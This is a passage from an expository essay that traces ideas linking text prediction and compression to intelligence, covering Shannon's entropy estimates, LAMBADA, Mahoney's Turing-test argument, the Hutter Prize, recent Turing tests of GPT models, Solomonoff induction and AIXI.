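These rows are not all comparable. Shannon's game removes punctuation and ignores capitals, while Scheibner and colleagues counted 93 different characters. A larger alphabet gives a predictor more to get wrong, but also more clues, since a full stop helps predict what comes next. Converting from tokens to characters adds further uncertainty. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a loss of 2.56 nats per token, or 3.7 bits, and calls this consistent with Shannon. That is 1.23 bits per character if a token averages three characters, but 0.77 if it averages 4.8, about the average Scheibner and colleagues found on web text.

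Memorization is a more serious problem. LLaMA's training text included Wikipedia, so it may have scored 0.71 partly by recalling the text. Its score of 0.84 on a book that had just gone online is probably closer to its real skill.

The Ukrainian test avoids most of these difficulties. The people and the models had the same sentences, all from news articles published after the models' training data ended. The guessing game gives only a range for the volunteers' loss, 0.60 to 1.20, and the best model's 0.72 falls within it. The model would be behind only if the volunteers' true loss was in the bottom fifth of that range. When Mahoney had a compression program whose true loss was known play the game, that loss was about two-thirds of the way up the program's range.

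Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured accuracy instead of bits. For *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, 60 people read the beginnings of random web documents and guessed one token at a time. The 38 who made at least 50 guesses were right 30% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 49% of the time on the same text. A model with 125 million parameters, about the size and quality of GPT-1, beat all but one player. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each hardly did better, scoring between 26% and 32%. The Redwood team thought some people could beat the small model, though not GPT-3, with a few more hours of practice. Nobody has trained at this game for years as people do at Go, so the result applies to ordinary able readers, not the best possible human predictor.

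### LAMBADA

Averages like these hide performance on the rare words that depend on understanding a whole scene. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) tests only those words. It uses passages of about five sentences from unpublished novels, and the task is to predict the final word. In one passage, a woman tells a man he only has to click the shutter, and the last sentence says he threw away his cigarette and took the ___. The missing word is "camera", which readers couldn't guess from the last sentence alone.

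To find such passages, the team first discarded any whose last word was fairly easy for four simple language models to predict. Two people in turn then had to guess the word from the whole passage, and ten others, given three guesses each, all had to fail to guess it from the last sentence alone. About one passage in 25 met these conditions, leaving 10,022. None of the language models the team then tested got more than 0.1% right, although the best scored 22% on ordinary passages from the same novels. Picking a random capitalised word from the passage scored 7.3%, because so many answers were names.

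Paperno and colleagues expected that a successful model would need longer memory and some ability to reason about what it remembered. They also argued that word prediction could test almost any aspect of understanding a text, and that raw text gave models nearly unlimited training material. This is one of the better pre-2018 judgements on the subject, right in direction and roughly right on mechanism, though they did not estimate how much text a model would need. GPT-2 scored 63% on their test in 2019, and Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 scored 76% without examples in the prompt and 86% with them. The transformer could look back at every earlier word in the passage, which is close to the memory Paperno and colleagues had in mind.

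GPT-3's score should be discounted somewhat. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) points out that GPT-3's training data included the collection of novels from which LAMBADA was drawn, and Brown and colleagues themselves estimated that 57% of the test passages were in the training data. The human standard is also uncertain. People solved every LAMBADA passage only because the team had discarded the ones they failed. The first reader missed about 85% of the passages offered, and Paperno and colleagues did not test the passages they kept on new readers, who would presumably have missed some.

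Machines therefore reached human-level prediction of ordinary text between 2018 and 2020. A model of GPT-1's quality predicted it better than almost all untrained people, and GPT-3 was much further ahead. On passages chosen because people could solve them, GPT-2 was clearly behind people and GPT-3 came close, with help from text it had seen. GPT-2 was still not a good conversationalist, which counts against the argument that a program able to predict text as well as people do could also pass the Turing test.

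## The argument that compressing text is equivalent to intelligence

Matt Mahoney, then at the Florida Institute of Technology, argued in 1999 that a machine that predicted text well enough could pass the Turing test. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote a fuller version of the argument as the rationale for his compression benchmark. Few people before 2018 made such a strong and explicit claim about text prediction.

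### From predicting text to answering questions

In the fuller version, Mahoney starts from the fact that what people say and write follows a probability distribution, P, in which "roses are red" is more likely than "roses red are". He infers that people must implicitly know P, since they produce it. He then assumes that the judge and the human contestant in a Turing test share the same P, and that the judge also uses it to recognise odd answers.

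A string of text can be a whole conversation. A machine that can compute P for any string can therefore take a question q and a possible answer a, and work out how likely a person is to give that answer:

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

Here qa is the question followed by the answer. In an invented example, if "What colour is the sky?" has a probability of one in a billion, and the same question followed by "Blue." has a probability of 0.6 in a billion, the machine answers "Blue." 60% of the time. If it chooses all its answers this way, they have the same distribution as the person's, so the judge can do no better than chance.

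Real people do not share a single probability distribution P, but Mahoney argued that this makes the Turing test easier for a machine. A judge who knows that people differ will attribute an unusual answer to individual variation.

The 1999 version went further. Mahoney, in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that ideal compression is harder than passing the Turing test. Let L be the distribution of the person's answers, M the machine's, and J what the judge expects a person to say. The judge picks the contestant whose answers are less surprising on average, so the machine wins when

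−Σ M(x) log J(x) < −Σ L(x) log J(x)

Suppose people asked about roses say "flowers" 60% of the time and "red" 40% of the time, and the judge expects exactly this. A person's answers then carry 0.97 bits of surprise on average, while those of a machine that always says "flowers" carry only 0.74 bits, so the machine wins. It would be a terrible compressor, though, because it gives "red" a probability of zero and would have an infinite log loss the first time someone said it. A machine can therefore win over this judge without learning the exact distribution that optimal compression requires.

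The proof assumes a naive judge, though. A judge who knew that machines always give the most common answer would identify this machine after a few questions.

### Gaps in the premises

The formula is correct by the definition of conditional probability, but the argument requires P to be the distribution of human conversation. Mahoney's benchmark instead measures compression of Wikipedia, where people rarely ask each other questions. A perfect predictor of Wikipedia would contain a great deal of knowledge about the world, but it might continue a judge's question as if it were the start of an article.

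The argument also assumes a perfect predictor, while real ones only come close, and how close they need to be depends on the judge. A judge who knows both P and the machine's distribution exactly gains, on average, evidence equal to the machine's log loss minus the entropy of the text for each character that a person writes. If the difference is 0.1 bits per character, 500 characters provide about 50 bits of evidence, or odds of roughly a quadrillion to one that a person wrote them. Almost no machine could fool such a judge for long. Ordinary judges use far less of the evidence, so a machine can pass well before it predicts perfectly, but the argument does not establish how accurate its predictions must be.

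Mahoney wrote that if a program could compress his Wikipedia sample as well as people can predict it, the problem of building a language model would be solved. But he called collecting the knowledge that an AI system needs for a particular application "a different problem", and said it was not known whether the benchmark would lead to AI.

### The Hutter Prize and its critics

In August 2006, Bowery (2006), in *Introducing the Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge*, announced a public contest based on this claim, with a fund of 50,000 euros for the smallest programs that could reproduce a sample of Wikipedia exactly. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist known for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, funded the prize. In 2020 he increased the sample to a gigabyte and the fund to 500,000 euros. He argues in the Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked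 Questions & Answers* that most people would consider a program generally intelligent if it compressed this file better than a human could.

Ben Rudiak-Gould objected on the day of the announcement that lossless compression rewards the wrong thing. A compressor must store every accidental detail of an article's wording, and he expected those details to take up most of the file. A perfect record of past physics experiments, he wrote, might contain a few kilobytes of theory and terabytes of randomness, so understanding the theory would hardly shrink it. Mahoney replied that Wikipedia is unusually clean text and that the random parts add the same amount to every contestant's file. He also thought that wording carries little information, since recording which of 1,000 possible phrasings a sentence uses takes only about 10 bits.

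GPT-2's results partly support both men. Radford and colleagues trained it in four sizes, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Between the smallest and the largest, the loss on a sample of Wikipedia fell by only 16%, from 1.17 to 0.98 bits per character, but the number of factual questions answered correctly rose more than fivefold. As Mahoney expected, noise did not stop the models from learning, but large gains in ability came with small gains in compression.

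Another objection was that people cannot compress text losslessly, so a test of human-like intelligence should not require it. Mahoney replied that people lack only the exact bookkeeping, and his reply has held up because computers do that part easily.

Rudiak-Gould preferred to have people judge conversations, as in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, although he admitted that the contest had inspired no interesting progress. Mahoney thought human judges were expensive and subjective, whereas a file size is exact. Developers have ended up with both methods, minimising log loss in pre-training and using human ratings in post-training.

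Other critics had more doubts about compression as a route to AI than as a test for it. On a mailing list in 2007, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepted that superb compression would be a sign of advanced AI. But he compared incrementally improving existing compressors to trying to reach the moon with better pogo sticks, and thought a different architecture was needed. He was right, since the breakthrough came from transformers trained on much more text. *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence* (Bowery, 2006) cited Hutter's proof about ideal agents, and David Kinny replied that we can't learn anything about AI with realistic resources from a method that needs absurd amounts of computation. Mahoney agreed that the prize served only the "lesser goal of language modeling".

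Two participants in the 2006 debate made predictions that can be checked. One, who signed as Niels, thought a program without creativity and perception was unlikely ever to write reasonable English by itself and would be unable to translate. GPT-3 could do both. Ian Parker suspected that a program with no real AI might win the prize and be hard to improve on, which is close to what happened. A record entry compressed the one-gigabyte file to about 116 megabytes, or 0.93 bits per character, well below Shannon's upper estimate of 1.3 for people. But the leading compressors were what Hutter calls "messy combinations of many ideas", and nobody has claimed that any of them can hold a conversation.

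This shows that a program with very narrow ability can get a low score on one file. It does not quite refute Hutter, because nobody has measured how well people predict that file, and a quarter of it is tables, links and other markup. GPT-2 also reached 0.93 bits per character on the first tenth of the file, after training on 40 gigabytes of other text, and it could attempt a range of tasks. The contest rules counted the size of the program and excluded graphics processors, so they kept out the kind of model that eventually provided the best evidence for the claim.

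### Prompting as Mahoney's formula

When a user prompts a language model with a question q and the model samples an answer a one token at a time, it is sampling from P(a | q). Prompting therefore applies Mahoney's formula, with the model's estimate in place of the true P.

Radford and colleagues extended the formula by adding the task to the string, giving p(output | input, task). A translation exercise, for example, can be written as a single sequence containing an instruction, an English text and its French version. Their reason for expecting this to work is close to Mahoney's. Training on labelled examples rewards a model for correctly predicting one part of such a sequence, while ordinary language modelling rewards it for correctly predicting the whole sequence, so a perfect language model would also predict that part perfectly. They cautioned that training might never get near this ideal.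 In small trials, models did learn tasks this way, but much more slowly than from labelled examples.

Web text also contains examples of many tasks, though nobody wrote them as exercises. One page in GPT-2's training data quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". A model that predicts the last word of that remark has done a little translation. Radford and colleagues collected about 8 million documents of such text by following links that Reddit users had rated well. They then tested GPT-2 with no further training.

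| Task | What the prompt contained | GPT-2's score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | The document, the conversation so far and "A:" | 55 | People, about 89 |
| Summarising a news story | The story and "TL;DR:" | 21.4 | Three random sentences from the story, 21.0; best system, 32.8 |
| Translating French into English | Example pairs and a new sentence | 11.5 | Best system trained without paired translations, 33.5 |
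| Answering factual questions from memory | Example questions with answers | 4.1% | Systems that search documents, 30–50% |

Higher is better in every row. Most of these scores are poor, and Radford and colleagues called the results far from usable, but they are still good evidence that the formula works. Removing "TL;DR:" lowered the summarising score by 6.4 points, so those characters cued the model to summarise. The translation score is surprising because the team had tried to remove foreign-language pages and found only about 10 megabytes of French left in the training text.

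GPT-3's in-context learning made the case much stronger, since its scores on trivia questions and on LAMBADA rose when the prompt included worked examples. In Mahoney's terms, the examples make q longer, which narrows the kind of text that should come next. GPT-3's arithmetic skill also fits Mahoney's remark in the 2006 debate that a good compressor would need to solve arithmetic problems to predict what follows "3+8=".

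The GPT-2 and GPT-3 results confirm that one predictor can do many tasks when someone writes the task as text. Neither shows that such a predictor would pass for a person, which depends on conversation. The formula covers conversation only if the training text contains enough of it and the prompt makes clear that one is taking place.

### Better compression and greater ability

Mahoney had looked for a link between compression and knowledge of language in 1999. He made versions of a Thomas Hardy novel, swapping pairs of letters within words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases. A program can undo each kind of swap, so the altered files contain the same information, but a compressor that relies on English spelling, grammar or sense will do worse on them. The swaps harmed better compressors more, which suggests that those compressors were using more of the structure of English. The best of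 the seven programs still needed 1.94 bits per character.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* tests whether skill at compressing text carries over to other kinds of data. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress small greyscale image patches to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG and FLAC, the standard formats for images and sound, managed 58.5% and 30.3%. These figures leave out the size of the model. A small transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia to 17.0% but made images and speech more than twice as large. Training on one file therefore produced a specialized compressor, while training a large model on varied text produced a fairly general one.

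The type of text matters for ability too. Huang and colleagues, who found the near-linear relation between bits per character and test scores, found a much weaker one when the text did not match the test, for example when they compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages. Scores on mathematics problems that models solved by writing programs tracked compression best on a mixture of code and mathematics papers. Their paper, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, shows that better prediction of a certain kind of text goes with better performance on tasks that resemble it, which is a more limited result than the universal principle it claims.

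Huang and colleagues left three Qwen models out of the mathematics comparison because the models had probably trained on the test questions. This was sensible, but it also made the fit tidier. They included only well-trained models, so a weak model might not fit the line. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) points out that earlier work treated code as a kind of natural language, although code has strict rules and little ambiguity, and argues that the relation needs to be tested separately for code.

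The link also weakens after post-training. Huang and colleagues tested only models that had not been post-trained, because post-training makes a model worse at compressing arbitrary text. It teaches the model the distribution of good replies to requests, which differs from the distribution of everything people write. A model can therefore become more useful and better at conversation while its compression gets worse, which is hard to reconcile with a strict equivalence between compression and intelligence.

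### Passing the Turing test

Controlled Turing tests of GPT models came later. Jones and Bergen (2024) recruited 500 people online for *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Each interrogator chatted for five minutes with either a person or a machine, then judged which it was. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules, 22%. They judged real people to be human only 67% of the time.

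A year later, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a harder version of the test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each interrogator talked to a person and a machine at the same time and chose which was human. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games played by students and paid online participants.

| Machine | Chosen as the human over a real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% |
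| Llama 3.1 405B without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without one | 21% |

The persona prompt instructed the model to act as a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, writes very short messages, uses some slang and does not know much about the world. The prompt without a persona still told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it recent news and details of the game. In Mahoney's formula the persona is part of q, so the model's need for one does not count against his argument. People also write differently depending on who they are and whom they are talking to.

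A perfect imitation of people would win about half of these games. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so it cannot have been matching the distribution of what people say. It came closer than real people did to what interrogators expected a person to sound like. Mahoney described this case in 1999, where a machine wins because the judge's expectations are a poor estimate of human behaviour. For example, some interrogators chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a real person. Passing this test is therefore weaker evidence of general intelligence than GPT-3's performance across many tasks.

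The experiments do not show that prediction alone is enough to pass, either, because nobody in these studies tested a model that had only learned to predict text. The GPT and Llama models had all been through post-training, which may have made passing harder by making them sound like helpful assistants, and easier by teaching them to follow instructions such as the persona prompt. People also helped by searching for a good prompt. Jones and Bergen chose theirs after trying five prompts and seven models. They consider it "a distinction without a difference" whether the credit belongs to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt, since developers could train a model to behave that way by default. That is reasonable if the question is whether machines can pass, but the difference matters for Mahoney's claim, which was about what it takes to pass.

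### Mahoney's claim of success

In *The Future of AI*, Mahoney (2025) wrote that he first proposed in 1999 that text prediction is all you need to pass the Turing test. This is a fair summary of his original argument, but it omits the condition that the prediction be ideal. In 2009 he still considered it an open question whether a machine could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone.

He was broadly right, and his view was uncommon. A newsgroup moderator refused to post the prize announcement, and several people who discussed the prize saw little connection between compression and intelligence. He was right that a machine could learn from text alone to answer a very wide range of questions. GPT-3 is the clearest case, and Llama 3.1, which also learned only from text, did about as well as real people in the 2025 Turing test. He was wrong about scale, since he thought that about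 a gigabyte of text would be enough.

He was partly right about how prediction would lead to intelligence. He correctly expected that programs would learn the structure of language from data, since decades of coding it by hand had failed, and that better prediction would bring knowledge and reasoning. He also foresaw that a good language model would need further work before it was useful, but he thought it would lack knowledge. GPT-3 had plenty of knowledge but needed post-training before it would reliably answer questions.

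## Solomonoff's universal predictor

Mahoney's argument assumes a perfect predictor without explaining where one could come from. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, had described a candidate 35 years earlier. In 1956 he suggested predicting how a sequence continues as one kind of problem to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". Nothing came of the conversation. Later that year, a talk by Chomsky on formal grammars led Solomonoff to think again about how a machine might infer rules from examples.

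### Weighing every program

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, set out four models of prediction. The one that matters here treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. Imagine tossing a coin to write a program, one bit at a time, for a universal computer, which is a computer that can run any program. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its chance. M(x) is the probability that the output of such a random program begins with the string x:

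M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

The predicted probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. This has the same form as Mahoney's formula for answering a question, with M in place of the distribution of human text. The method is now called Solomonoff induction.

Suppose the string so far is 010101 and only two programs fit it. Their lengths here are invented.

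| Program | Length | Weight | Its next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 forever | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then 1 forever | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1 |

The weights add up to 9/256, of which the repeating program contributes 8/256, so the forecast is 8/9 for a 0 and 1/9 for a 1. If a 1 comes next, the repeating program is ruled out, and the predictor gives every later 1 a probability of 1. A full calculation would include infinitely many other programs, most of them long and therefore given little weight. The method gives simpler explanations more weight but keeps any complicated one that still fits the data.

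### The error bound

The 1964 paper contained few rigorous results, as its abstract admits. Solomonoff published the main theorem in 1978. It applies to any source of bits whose probabilities some program can compute. Call the source μ, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. At each step t, compare the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives to a 1 with the true probability, and square the difference. The theorem limits the expected total of these squares over an endless sequence:

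Σₜ E[(M(1 | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − μ(1 | x₁…xₜ₋₁))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

The constant is about 0.347, so a source with a 1,000-bit description gives a bound of about 347, which limits how often the forecast can be badly wrong. Some authors leave out the division by two because they add up the errors on both symbols, 0 and 1.

| Forecast differs from the true probability by at least | Expected number of steps, at most |
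|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,390 |
| 0.1 | 34,700 |
| 0.01 | 3.5 million |

The proof works because the true source is always one of the hypotheses. Suppose the 8-bit program in the example is the source. However long the sequence grows, M never falls below that program's weight of 1/256, so the predictor's total log loss never exceeds 8 bits. It loses 4.8 bits on 010101, 3.2 on the surprising 1, and nothing after that. When the source is random, the same reasoning shows that the predictor's expected log loss exceeds that of someone who knows the source by at most K(μ) bits in total. By a standard inequality, a squared error of s at one step means at least 2s / ln 2 bits of extra log loss, so dividing K(μ) by 2 / ln 2 gives the bound.

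### What the theorem leaves out

According to the theorem, a single predictor that is given no information about the source will eventually forecast any computable source almost as well as someone who knows it. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, quote the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky calling the theory "the most important discovery since Gödel".

But no program can compute the predictor exactly. Calculating M would require knowing which programs will eventually print x, and no general method can tell a slow program from one that will never print x. Running more programs for longer gives better estimates of M but doesn't show how far off they are. Solomonoff nevertheless wrote, in a 2009 summary in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, that incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction", and he suggested using the method in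 a very strong AI system for general problem solving.

The theorem also guarantees little about finite data when the source is complicated. Nobody knows how long the shortest description of human writing is. If it were 10 billion bits, the bound on total squared error would be about 3.5 billion. The squared error at one step can't exceed 1, so the theorem would allow useless forecasts for the first 3.5 billion bits, or about 430 megabytes of plain text. Description lengths also depend on the choice of computer. An engineer could design one on which "print 010101, then 1 forever" is the shorter program, and Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, points out that a bad enough choice can make the error bound arbitrarily large.

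Young raises another difficulty. Solomonoff's predictor continues one sequence, whereas developers train a language model on many separate documents. Joining the documents into one string adds information that was not in them, such as their order. Young's version keeps a weight on every universal computer and updates the weights after each document. He proves that this predictor belongs to the same family as Solomonoff's and that its average extra error shrinks to zero as the number of documents grows.

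### AIXI: prediction plus reward

A predictor does not choose actions, so Hutter designed an ideal agent, AIXI, which he set out at length in a 2004 book. After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could produce these in response to its actions, drops those that conflict with the history so far, and weights the rest by 2^−length, as Solomonoff did. It then calculates the expected total reward of every possible plan, allowing for what it would learn along the way, and takes the first action of the best plan.

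Suppose two programs remain, with weights of 8/9 and 1/9, and the agent can press one of two levers. Both programs predict that the left lever always gives a reward of 1. The likelier program predicts that the right lever gives nothing, and the other predicts that it gives 5. With one press remaining, the agent should choose the left lever, since the right lever gives only 5/9 on average. With ten presses remaining, choosing the left lever every time gives a total of 10. Trying the right lever first, and then keeping to whichever lever is better, gives 13.6 on average. The forecasts are the same in both cases, but the best action depends on the reward and on how far ahead the agent plans.

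In this theory, prediction is therefore one half of intelligence. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, likewise calls Solomonoff induction a foundation of AIXI but says that prediction alone is not enough for acting well. Hutter's confidence in the predictive half also led him to fund a prize for compressing Wikipedia.

GPT-3 fits Hutter's division between prediction and reward fairly well. It was trained without reward and could attempt a wide range of tasks, but a person had to supply the goal by writing a prompt. Developers later trained predictors with reward to turn them into agents. If AIXI is read as a design to build, Hutter was wrong about how neatly prediction and reward would combine. AIXI plans by weighing every sequence of actions against every program, and no working system does anything like that.

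### Training networks on random programs

Training by log loss gives a mathematical reason to connect neural networks with Solomonoff's predictor. Suppose the training data consist of many short sequences of coin tosses, each from a coin with a different bias. After 70 heads and 30 tails, a network does best to predict heads with roughly 70% probability, so it has to learn to infer the coin's bias from the tosses so far. In general, a predictor achieves the lowest possible average log loss by weighting each source's forecast by how common the source was in training and how well it fits the sequence so far. This is one account of how in-context learning could arise.

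If random programs on a universal computer replace the coins, the ideal predictor for the training data is Solomonoff's. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that training on such data leads to his predictor as the number of samples, the length of the programs and their running time all grow without limit. The proof assumes that the network can represent the answer and that training will find it, assumptions they call unrealistic. They also proved that training can still lead to a universal predictor when the sampling favours programs with interesting output instead of relying on fair coin tosses. Favouring such programs raised their yield 137-fold.

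They then generated programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained several kinds of network on about 16 billion symbols of output. Since nobody can compute the ideal score, they compared the networks with a loose estimate based on the length of the programs behind each sequence. All the networks beat this estimate, and larger ones did better. Transformers trained this way also became slightly more accurate on 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

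A simpler family of sources allowed an exact test, because the best possible predictor for it is known and computable. In these sources, each bit depends on a varying number of the bits before it. A large transformer matched the best predictor almost perfectly on sequences of 256 bits, the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 bits the transformers failed, while an older kind of recurrent network did better. So a network can learn to imitate an ideal predictor for a limited family of sources, but the imitation can fail just outside its training conditions.

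Neither the proof nor the experiments involved a model like GPT-3. Grau-Moya and colleagues say only that one could argue that large language models' abilities are a sign of a "rough approximation of Solomonoff induction". Human text is also a very different mixture from the output of random programs, which they consider an advantage because people write about the things people want done.

A network that comes close to Solomonoff's ideal predictor on average can still do much worse than the ideal on particular sources. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers a predictor whose total expected log loss is within η bits of the best possible. Its extra squared error, averaged over sources in their training proportions, is at most a constant times η. But on a single source with a K-bit description, the extra error can grow in proportion to η × 2^K, and the paper proves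 that this worst case arises for infinitely many sources. For K = 20 the multiplier is about a million. Terrible forecasts after an opening that almost never occurs in training have little effect on a predictor's average loss, but the predictor will make them every time on a source that always begins with that opening.

This could explain why a model can do well on average and fail badly on something unusual. It also makes a low log loss weaker evidence that the model meets Solomonoff's guarantee, which covers every computable source.

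### Are language models approximations of it?

Young's earlier paper with Witbrock, *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024), presents the resemblance as a set of hypotheses, including that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than other networks do.

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to have proved the connection between language models and Solomonoff's predictor. They turn a trained model into a family of programs, each containing a compressed copy of the text x, the number of steps needed to decompress it, and a random seed for continuing it. Every program's output begins with x, so the sum of their weights can't exceed M(x). A model that predicts x better compresses it into fewer bits, which raises the sum. The argument is sound up to this point. Wan and Mei then claim that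 the sum approaches M(x) as the loss falls, and that the model's next-token probabilities therefore approximate Solomonoff's forecasts.

The last step does not follow. In the example with 010101, the program that switches to 1s has a weight of 1/256, which is a valid lower limit on the true total of 9/256. But a forecast based on that program alone predicts a 1 with certainty, while the full sum gives it a probability of 1/9. Wan and Mei also build the model into the computer, so its billions of parameters don't count towards the length of the programs. Solomonoff's theory allows this because it leaves the choice of universal computer open, but nearly everything the model has learned then goes into that choice.

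Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) take the opposite side in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They argue mainly that log loss rewards a model for matching whatever distribution its training data have, and involves neither listing programs nor favouring short ones. If a trained network does prefer short programs, they argue, the preference must come from the data, the architecture or some added procedure. They say this does not prove that a transformer could never learn such a method. They accept Wan and Mei's lower limit and object only to treating it as an approximation of the whole.

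They also tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared each model with a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 can never trail it by more than 3.32 bits, for the same reason that the predictor in the example never loses more than 8 bits. On each model's worst sequence of 24 digits, the best model trailed the code by 4.5 bits, the median model by 36.5 and the worst by 128.

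That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the limit of 3.32 bits comes from the chosen weight of 0.10. Solomonoff's predictor gives the counting code a weight that depends on the length of its shortest program. If that program were 50 bits long, the predictor could trail the code by 50 bits without violating his guarantee. Longer runs of up to 256 digits give better evidence. The three models closest to the limit settled at a roughly constant gap of 7 to 13 bits, while three others kept falling further behind, which a mixture containing the code could not do indefinitely.

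In a separate experiment, Zenil and colleagues gave several predictors 16 bits from a hidden rule and tested them on the next 64. A small transformer trained on just those 16 bits got 54% right, barely better than guessing. A mixture of all the candidate rules that fitted the bits got 65% when it gave shorter rules more weight, as Solomonoff proposed, and 75% when it weighted them equally. Having the right list of rules greatly improved prediction, even without a preference for short ones.

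Language models do resemble Solomonoff's predictor, but only in a limited way. Log-loss training pushes a network towards weighing the possible sources of a text by how well they fit, and tests on simple sources confirm that networks can learn to do this. Language models are not known to weigh all programs, or to weigh them by length, as Solomonoff's predictor does. The Google DeepMind review also cites systematic departures from Bayesian prediction in leading models, so they weigh sources by fit only approximately.

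Solomonoff was broadly right that a general method for continuing sequences would be a good basis for general problem solving. He was partly right about the mechanism. Combining many explanations according to how well they fit resembles what trained networks do, but he imagined a search through programs, while the networks learned by gradually adjusting their parameters. His method applied to any kind of data, and he made no claim about how much text would be needed.

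### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky used this theory in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*, to suggest that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn a great deal from little data. In a world where the average IQ is 140, people notice that stars are changing brightness in a code, one bit per second. After a month and a half they have received about half a megabyte, which encodes a picture. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals. From a handful of them, physicists work out much of the physics of the senders' universe, and humanity eventually outwits the senders. The people stand for an AI and the slow-witted aliens for us.

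Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently, and that Solomonoff induction shows how much more is possible. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

In its weak form, the claim is true but trivial, because Solomonoff's predictor gives every computable theory some weight before it has seen any frames. The claim is interesting only if the frames raise the weight of general relativity relative to simpler theories. Suppose general relativity takes 100 more bits to write down than "things speed up downwards at a constant rate". If both theories predict the frames equally well, general relativity's weight stays 2^100 times smaller, however many such frames arrive.

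The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal makes this objection in physical terms. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them ten billion times harder. On a webcam, they fall side by side with no visible attraction, which counts slightly against Newton's theory. Evidence for Einstein's theory came from measurements such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. As a further warning, titotal used two sample pictures, of an apple and some grass, that were computer graphics made without any law of gravity.

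Real models have used vastly more data than the people in the story. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text come to about 76,000 times as many bits as the first picture. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) used 165 gigabytes of data, including images and sound as well as text, or about 315,000 times as many bits. Yudkowsky was describing a theoretical limit and made no claim about how much data real systems would need, though the story would be badly wrong on scale if read as a forecast. His general point that learners waste most of their evidence may well be right, but the falling apple is a poor example of it.

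The story also makes learning look easier than it is. Its physicists already had centuries of mathematics and physics to draw on when the first star flickered. GPT-3 likewise learned quickly from a prompt only after training on an enormous amount of text.

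## How much text a predictor was thought to need

Solomonoff's theory gives no figure for how much text a real learner needs. Several people before 2018 offered figures, usually near a billion, but they were counting different things: bits of machine memory, bits of human memory, characters of text, or parameters. With very good compression, a character of English takes about one bit, so a billion bits can hold about a billion characters.

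### Turing's billion bits

Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits would do well at the imitation game, now called the Turing test. An average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. The paper gives reasons for the storage figure, although Mahoney wrote that Turing did not explain it. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing favoured the low end and thought that people used only a small part of that capacity for higher thinking and most of the rest for storing visual impressions. For comparison, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 binary digits.

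Turing estimated how much memory a machine would need, but made no claim about how much text it would have to read. He first imagined people writing the program by hand, and calculated that sixty of them, each producing a thousand digits a day, might finish in fifty years, for a total of about 1.1 billion digits. He thought "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and proposed a simple program that would learn as a child does, from roughly as much teaching. He also argued that reward and punishment alone would carry too little information, so the teacher would need a language as well.

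Under Turing's standard, the machine needs to win only 30% of the time. In Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment, interrogators chose Llama 3.1 405B over a real person 38% of the time, even without a persona prompt. At the usual 16 bits each, its 405 billion parameters occupy about 6.5 trillion bits, or 6,500 times Turing's figure. A much smaller model might also pass, so his error may be smaller.

### A lifetime's gigabyte

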